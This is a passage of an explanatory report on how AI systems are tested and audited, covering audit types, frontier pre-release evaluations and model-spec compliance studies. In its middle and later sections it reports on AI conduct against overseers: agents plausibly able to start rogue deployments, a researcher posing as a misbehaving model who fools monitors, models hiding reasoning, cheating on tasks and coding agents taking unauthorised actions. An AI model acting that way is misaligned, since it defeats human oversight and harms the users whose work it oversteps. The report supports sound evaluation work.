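# Testing and Auditing AI Systems: What an Adequate Regime Requires and Who Would Run It

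## What it means to test or audit an AI system

Testing an AI system means running it under known conditions and recording what it does. Auditing is broader: an independent party checks the developer's claims, the system and the developer's working practices against a stated standard, using information the public does not see. Both borrow methods from older fields, mainly software engineering and accounting, but those methods are hard to apply to AI systems.

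A developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides whether to release it. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus its instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level. Frontier models attract much of the concern about testing, partly because people understand the newest systems least (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) and partly because developers still make most of the decisions about how to test them.

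### Why learned behaviour needs different tests

In a program that calculates sales tax, a programmer writes the rule in a line of code. To test it, a tester enters a price of 100 and a rate of 20 per cent and expects the program to return 20. Software engineers call this expected answer a test oracle. If the program returns anything else, the tester reports a fault, and somebody can find the faulty line and correct it.

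Developers train a machine learning model instead of writing a line of code for each behavior. They feed a network an enormous number of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the network's nodes when the output misses the target. These connection strengths, called weights, determine how the finished model responds to an input. A tester could print out every weight and still not find a statement of what the model will do when a user asks for medical advice.

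*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a learned system has no test oracle, meaning defined expected values to compare its output with, and that the output can change even when the input stays the same. The tester may still know the right answer to a sum or a chess problem, but a legal memo has many acceptable versions, so someone has to judge whether the system's version is acceptable.

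Faults in a machine learning system may also lie outside the learning algorithm. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, observes that an algorithm may contain no bug and still produce a model that departs from what people wanted, because the data stand in for the specification. Suppose a company uses twenty years of its own hiring decisions to train a model that ranks job applicants. If its managers favoured men, the model will probably favour men too, even if the code is flawless. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework as places to look for faults.

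Testers can partly substitute for an oracle by giving the same input to several systems built for the same job and investigating where their outputs disagree. They can also change a detail that should not matter, such as the name at the top of a CV, and check whether the output changes. These methods expose inconsistency but miss errors that all the systems share, and Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may have weaknesses in common.

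Testers also need to know how a system will handle inputs nobody tried. A handful of correct sums gives good grounds to trust the tax program on other prices, because the same line of code handles them all. Correct answers from a learned model give weaker grounds for trusting it on other inputs. The test questions may have been in the training data, which inflates the score. The real task may differ from anything in training, which may cause the model to fail. And a general-purpose system works in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers cannot anticipate every use, let alone test it. A score on a fixed set of questions is evidence about those questions and similar ones, but it does not measure how similar the real work is to them.

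### Capability, tendency and company practice

Whether an AI system can do something, whether it tends to do it, and whether its developer manages the risk are three separate questions that people often confuse. For example, a system may be able to break into a server. It may or may not do so when that is the quickest way to finish an unrelated task. The developer may or may not have monitoring that would catch the attempt and a manager with the authority to withdraw the system.

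One clear success on a capability test shows that the system can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can hide a capability the system has. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully.

Researchers call a tendency a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It produces the best allocation when age and gender play no part, so a test of skill alone could miss that its allocations are consistently unfair or inefficient when they do play a part.

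The same paper gives the difference a mathematical form. With a capability, more is always better, and a standard formula from the study of exam results fits:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply failure turns into success. The function σ climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where ability equals difficulty. With a tendency, too little and too much can both spoil the result. The paper's example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot, an over-cautious one takes the ten dollars, and both do worse than they could. The formula therefore needs a lower limit, b₁, and an upper limit, b₂:

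P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its maximum is 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability formula.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families towards one extreme or the other, estimated θ on one set of tasks and predicted behaviour on different ones. Capability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The researchers induced these tendencies through prompting, so the result is weaker evidence about tendencies that a model picks up in training.

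Measuring the propensities of AI systems is a new practice. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. One language model wrote the questions and labelled each with the range of the propensity that leads to the right answer. A second model, which did not see the labels, judged the range for 8,374 questions on a seven-point scale. Its range matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one point of the label for 83.2%. This comparison checked the questions and did not measure any AI system's propensities.

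Judging a company's practices requires a different kind of evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance acting together, and that a model can do harm even if the developer only uses it in-house. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole. Even excellent test results provide little assurance if a thief can copy the weights, or if executives press the safety team to sign off early to meet a launch date.

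### Evaluation, red-teaming, assessment and audit

People often use "audit", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group. A reader who learns that a company has "audited" its product may therefore have very little idea what the audit involved.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. For example, a model might be given 500 programming problems, a time limit and a fixed set of tools. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for inputs that cause harmful behaviour or get past the safeguards. Bogen distinguishes red-teaming to find unforeseen harms, which takes a broad mix of testers free to choose their own approach, from red-teaming to check whether a particular safeguard holds, which takes specialists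 and perhaps a fixed procedure. A team recruited for one purpose may be badly suited to the other.

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. They use "assessment" for any exercise that involves evaluation, verification or both. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" as a similarly broad term for work by outsiders.

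An audit evaluates a system or process against a standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the rules, plans and specifications that apply to them. An evaluation can report only that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but an auditor must also decide whether 40% is acceptable. That requires a criterion, which is a written statement of required behaviour or practice, precise enough for a test to reveal a violation.

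The meaning of "audit" still varies. Under the definition in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, a company can audit itself. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information. The stricter definition is the useful one when the public has to rely on the result.

### Who does the checking

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that audits are conventionally divided into three types according to who carries them out. The auditing of company accounts is a familiar comparison.

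| Type of check | Company accounts | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-party | The finance department checks its own books | A developer's staff test their own model |
| Second-party | A bank checks a borrower's books under the terms of a loan | A public agency checks a face-recognition product it is buying for bias |
| Third-party | An independent accounting firm examines the books against accounting standards | A regulator examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale |

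First-party checkers, who work for the developer, have the most access. They can inspect training data and unfinished versions of a model, while outsiders, as Raji and colleagues noted in 2020, often get only the outputs. But employees also have the most to lose from bad news. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models. Financial auditing addresses this conflict by giving an outside auditor access to the company's books.

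Auditors were slow to examine computer systems directly. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, a corporate scandal and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, which made direct examination more urgent. An AI auditor who sees only a model's outputs is in a position similar to that of auditors who worked around the computer.

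"Third-party" does not guarantee independence either. A consultant whom the developer picks and pays may count as a third party, but Raji and colleagues would not necessarily call that external oversight, because external overseers must not be employed by or under contract with the company they examine. Journalists and academics often meet that requirement, and their investigations have exposed some of the worst failures, though by convention such investigations are not called audits.

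### Doing what its builders want, and being safe

Alignment is the usual word for an AI system acting in line with human intentions and values. Bengio and colleagues say these can be the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Their glossary defines safety as a system being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious use. Only a malfunction involves a system failing to work as its developer or user intended. A system that writes a convincing scam message for a fraudster does what its user intended, and a developer with harmful aims could train a system to serve those aims.

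Builders with no harmful aims can still want something different from the public. Raji and colleagues give the example of companies that make predictive tools for police forces. These companies naturally put their police customers' needs first, while people in the neighbourhoods under watch may have other expectations. Financial incentives can create the same conflict. If a system lets people make fake sexual images of others without consent, much of the harm falls on the victims. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure because the cost of developing the product leaves out part of the harm to society.

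Raji and colleagues compare an AI system that works as specified but causes harm to a power station that runs reliably but pollutes the river. They also imagine a tool that screens families for child abuse. Too many false alarms would tear apart families that could have recovered, while too many misses would leave children who needed rescue to be hurt or killed. Engineers can adjust the balance between these errors, but no accuracy figure can determine what the balance should be. An auditor who checks only whether the tool meets its specification will accept the builders' choice without examining it.

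### How AI auditing developed

Outsiders carried out the early audits, after products had been released. The best-known, Gender Shades, found that commercial face-analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2020 Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed that companies audit their own systems before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They borrowed from aviation, medicine and finance and, lacking a more formal standard, used the company's own declared principles. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) quoted Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who called AI auditing largely "an aspirational category". In the same year Raji and colleagues shifted the emphasis to outside audits, arguing that internal ones tend to overlook the concerns of affected communities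 and invite conflicts of interest. They surveyed audit systems in other industries and identified five features that determine how well an audit works: what it covers, how independent the auditor is, what the auditor may see, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen afterwards. A 2021 New York City law, for example, requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT reports that its scope appears too narrow to have changed much in how employers behave. Attention has since moved to frontier models. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

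### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a standard, which the auditor needs in order to judge whether the developer has fallen short. Someone then has to choose and pay the auditor, preferably without giving the developer influence over the findings. Next, the auditor and the developer agree on which models, records and staff the auditor may examine, and what the auditor may publish. Testing before release begins only after that, and it has to account for the fact that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The auditor weighs the results and states how much confidence they support. After release, the developer changes the system and users find new uses for it, so the auditor tests it again and investigates what has gone wrong. The law determines which of these steps are required, and some body has to supervise the auditors.

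## How advanced AI systems are tested today

The developer of a new frontier model usually tests it first, then gives one or more outside evaluators a few days or weeks to test it. The developer then releases the model with a system card, a report that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

### The path to release

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes two stages of internal tests. Staff first check whether the model has a capability that the developer's safety framework treats as dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The framework is the developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for, what threshold it applies, and what it does about those risks. If the model has a dangerous capability, staff add safeguards, test whether they work, and judge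 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators test a model when its developer invites them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI gave METR the last saved version of the model, a "railfree" variant, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up. METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

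The developer also writes the system card, so it decides whether to name the evaluator and how much of the findings to include. Evaluators' own rights to publish vary by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed companies about these rights. The survey's answer options included allowing evaluators to publish after release without the company's approval, and having the company publish the report itself after a review. The developer decides whether to release the model, and METR and other private evaluators cannot block a release.

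Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment of advanced AI systems as it stood in December 2025. They found large gaps in all seven areas they examined: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. Developers and evaluators narrowed some of these gaps during 2026.

### Reporting and access

System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, without describing their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently cited third-party assessment without naming the assessors, so outsiders could not tell how rigorous the work was or whether the assessors were free to discuss it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, set a better example by publishing its own results on pre-release checkpoints and comparing them with human experts' scores.

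In 2026 METR began opening its reports with a statement of what the company being assessed had the right to redact and whether METR's conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers now know when something important is missing, but they still cannot see it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

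Most evaluators in 2025 still had only black-box access, meaning they could see a model's inputs and outputs but nothing else. Even that access could be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues describe severe limits on the number of queries, bugs that appeared only after hours of testing, and developers who updated a model in the middle of a test or substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy. Any of these can spoil a result without the evaluator noticing.

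Government testers generally saw more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, which Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of deeper access. The two bodies found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch, which is some of the best evidence that outside testing can change a product. Governments publish little about such work, although AISI publishes more than most. In July 2025, Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and five other participants announced a joint test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

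Private evaluators gained more access to AI companies' models in 2026. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access".

### Time and rigour

Brundage and colleagues suggest that time and resources may be the biggest obstacle to rigorous assessment. Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, while certification in aviation takes months. They also have fewer staff and much less computing power than the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, companies gave the longest continuous access they had allowed an outsider before release as "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". The form also offered "more than five weeks". miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for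 Frontier AI Models*, collected figures for individual models:

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About one week for most of the work |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 22 days from first checkpoint to preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
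| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days for two checkpoints |

Five cases with different evaluators cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that the time was getting longer.

More time would not solve every problem, because results can be imprecise and can depend on scoring rules. METR often reports a model's "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that it classified as cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range METR considers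 reliable. If a company had set a safety threshold at 100 hours, the scoring rule alone would have determined whether the model crossed it.

Advanced AI systems may have become harder to test during 2026. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

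### Standards and repeat testing

Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each test from scratch, under confidential contracts that regulators and the public rarely see. Evaluators make different assumptions about who might do harm and how, and often don't state what would count as a failure. METR (2025) describes two early standards that address parts of this problem. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. STREAM sets out what a company should disclose to show that its evaluations are rigorous, though so far it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons.

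Neither is a standard for a full audit, and in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that none existed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. They do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

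Most assessments also cover a system at only one point in time. Developers change their systems frequently, and Brundage and colleagues found that they often did so without first letting outsiders test the new version. The tool stampr-AI can detect some of these changes from outside by checking a model's "fingerprint", but it can't show whether a change matters for safety.

Assessments of a whole company can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of that possibility nearly four months after 15 July.

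METR now favours assessing companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release a model. It ran one exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. This still falls well short of the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want, in which automated checks would flag changes that make earlier findings out of date.

### From testing models to examining companies

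Outside assessments in 2025 mostly examined models and paid little attention to the companies developing them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They found a few early steps beyond model testing, and the most thoroughly documented is METR's review of a report on sabotage by AI.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Much of the argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. An outside reviewer could therefore check the argument by looking for evidence that any of these claims was wrong.

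METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the risk report and a critique by its own staff, and completed a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview when it published.

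A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR agreed that the risk was low, although it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR could not verify everything Anthropic told it, including estimates of how much Anthropic had scaled up training between models.

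METR (2026) conducted a similar review in March, examining an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In another review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered the evidence in the company's report inadequate. METR gave little weight to a survey of model use that the report cited, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions.

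METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies shared their best internal models and non-public information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

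METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Covering such notes matters because current models do their hard thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it. METR's *Updates* record a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October 2026, which also uncovered new vulnerabilities.

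### Who takes part, and on whose terms

Outside testing before release is largely voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done with the developer's cooperation, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three were done on Chinese models without the developers' involvement. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, and described Meta, Mistral and xAI as working with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic.

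The evaluators are small organisations too. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, more than 100 of them technical staff at the UK institute. METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each assessed the safety of the other's systems. Another developer has expertise and computing power that a small nonprofit can't match. But it competes for the same customers and has its own reputation to protect, so it is a poor substitute for an independent evaluator.

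Participation grew in 2026. Google and Meta joined the Frontier Risk Report, and a group of companies including Anthropic signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic also took on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Independence improved less. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs the companies' cooperation to do them. The agreements behind the Frontier Risk Report gave no company the right to approve the final text, which METR called a meaningful improvement. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. METR also admits that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering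 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked under older terms for their October review, because they had agreed to it before Anthropic announced its new access policy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

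### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them, and few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Outsiders can still check a developer's reasoning, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. But repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require trade secrets or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. The Forum therefore favours using outside assessments when they are most likely to produce useful results, and only in as much depth as is useful, with the developer making both decisions.

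The sabotage review supports the Forum's point about knowledge. METR could ask about pressure on the chain of thought, but only Anthropic had the training records needed to check. The review also shows why internal work is not enough, since Anthropic's first answer was too reassuring.

Security is also a concern, because an evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

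Confidentiality is a weaker reason to limit what evaluators see. Four competing companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month, which suggests that companies can give evaluators deep access and still protect their secrets. Secrecy mainly limits what the public learns. METR considered the redactions in the 2025 sabotage report reasonable, but in November 2026 Anthropic withheld much more, saying the information could help other developers move faster, and readers had to take a large part of METR's reasoning on trust. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but say it doesn't come close to explaining all the gaps in public reporting.

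The launch date, which the developer sets, is a more likely reason than confidentiality for how little time outside evaluators get. An evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can keep a secret for six weeks as easily as for one. METR spent ten weeks on the sabotage review, when Claude Opus 4 was already in use, whereas the UK institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. METR was reviewing an argument rather than testing a model, but this is less likely than the launch date to explain the difference.

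## Deciding what to test and against what standard

Before an audit begins, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what the auditor will examine and what would count as a failure. The auditor might examine a model, a deployed system or a whole company, and might judge it against the developer's own documents, the law or a technical standard. These choices can determine the audit's result before any testing begins.

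### Choosing what to examine

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole by one part.

They call one of these "portfolio blindness", which means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the rest. A frontier developer has many models and systems at any time, including unfinished checkpoints, versions for particular customers and internal tools. An auditor might correctly find that the controls on a public chatbot work well, while the company's engineers use an agent that has much broader permissions and that no outsider has seen.

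"Configuration drift" happens when the system changes after the audit, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose an auditor tests an assistant that cannot send email, and the developer adds that ability two weeks later. The audit report no longer describes the product, so somebody has to monitor such changes after release.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the system around it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary tasks and counted the runs in which an agent did something the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a product that asks the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4.6 in only one of these products would have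 learned little about how it behaves in the other.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. Suppose a fraudster asks an AI system in one chat to summarise what is publicly known about a pensioner, and in another to write a friendly letter in the style of a bank. Each request may look harmless, but together they produce a scam. Conversely, strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

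The fourth error is to confuse the product's security with the company's. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but leave the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

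They conclude that the whole company is the best unit for an audit. That includes its computing hardware, because a developer that cannot account for its computing power may have a training run that the auditor doesn't know about. An audit of a single product can still be useful if the report names the exact version and limits its conclusions to that version.

### Where the standard could come from

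Some developers publish a behaviour document, which describes how their models should act. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written at the research organisation GovAI, Chan counted only two such developers, OpenAI with its Model Spec and Anthropic with its constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that changes as the company learns from experience. Each section has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict.

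Anthropic notes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, so an auditor has to check whether it applies to the model being tested. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect" the constitution's ideals, and promises to be open about the differences. Behaviour documents generally don't state how often a model may break a rule before the developer treats it as a failure. Chan suggests that developers define such a pass mark.

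Safety frameworks set thresholds mainly for catastrophic risks. Chan points out that xAI's August 2025 framework described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. Such a change had led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make frequent antisemitic comments a month earlier. A framework may also not specify how to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the scoring rule can determine the result, as it could have with GPT-5.6 Sol.

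Statutes have the advantage that the developer did not write them, but few of their rules describe what an AI system should do. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents and asked three language models whether an AI assistant could obey or break each rule in a single response or action. A majority of the models answered yes for 68% of the rules in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents, 32% in laws on AI transparency and 25% in rules on financial conduct. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The system makes the disclosure, but the legal duty falls on the company. The low percentages make statutes a poor source of behavioural tests, but an auditor can still use them as a standard for the company and check compliance through records and interviews.

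Existing rules also leave some risks out. Brundage and colleagues compared coverage of misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judged that company policies fully covered only information security. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, did not cover social harms, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covered them only partly.

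Technical standards mostly concern how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. A company can earn a certificate by having suitable policies, clear responsibilities and a process for assessing risk, but the certificate does not show that any model passed a behavioural test. European harmonised standards have more legal force, because a company that follows one is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. However, the European Commission's first request for these standards covered high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, not general-purpose models.

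### How well models follow their developers' documents

Behaviour documents contain the most testable rules, and researchers have begun to use them as standards. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the modest requirement that a model should satisfy its developer's document when the developer's own model is the judge. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 20 prompts for each of 118 statements and tested 16 models from six developers. Three of the developers had a document to test against. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google figure is the least informative because it relies on rules for Sparrow, an older research chatbot, and Chan doubts whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

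Some low scores reflected a badly worded rule. OpenAI's document told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked several models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life.

Rules can also conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, but on 5.1% of those where they disagreed sharply. Some of these requests exposed contradictions. For example, refusing a request that might be legitimate research broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering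 it broke a safety rule.

The three AI judges in that study often disagreed about what the rules meant. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science was inaccurate in itself. Human auditors could easily disagree in the same way.

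Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a faulty rule, since the models may have had different training. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the text itself. The researchers split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for pairs of rules with equal authority that no response could satisfy together. It flagged 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error, and asks for only code in reply. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, but under another, the code should run. An auditor who finds such a conflict should report a fault in the standard instead of failing the model.

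Even when the rules are clear, the score depends heavily on how the auditor measures compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 prompts on 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, without adversarial tricks or agents carrying out tasks.

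Rhodes and Singer asked four questions about each rule, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the Model Spec's firmest rules at least once, but violated them in only 36.2% of its individual answers. OpenAI could truthfully report that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, while a critic could truthfully report that it broke 71% of the firmest rules. GPT-4o also predated the tested version of the Model Spec by more than a year. In a smaller comparison, the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7% of these rules and GPT-4o broke 41.5%.

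Changing the judge changed the models' scores much more than their ranking. When Rhodes and Singer regraded a sample of the answers with two other AI judges, GPT-4o's violation rate on its firmest rules ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the judge, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The ranking is reliable enough for a buyer who wants the most compliant model, but an auditor with a pass mark has a serious problem, because the choice of judge could decide whether a model passes.

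### Turning a rule into a criterion

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should act "within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". Chan found that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discussed destructive actions but did not clearly evaluate the broader rule, including whether the model pauses for approval when it should. To test whether an agent stays within its authorised task, an auditor would need to define what counts as a violation, rate its severity, choose scenarios, decide how to score the agent's behaviour and set a threshold.

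Qu and colleagues give a usable definition of a violation. In slightly simplified notation, an action x is a violation if:

x ∉ A and (W(x) ≠ ∅ or R(x) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

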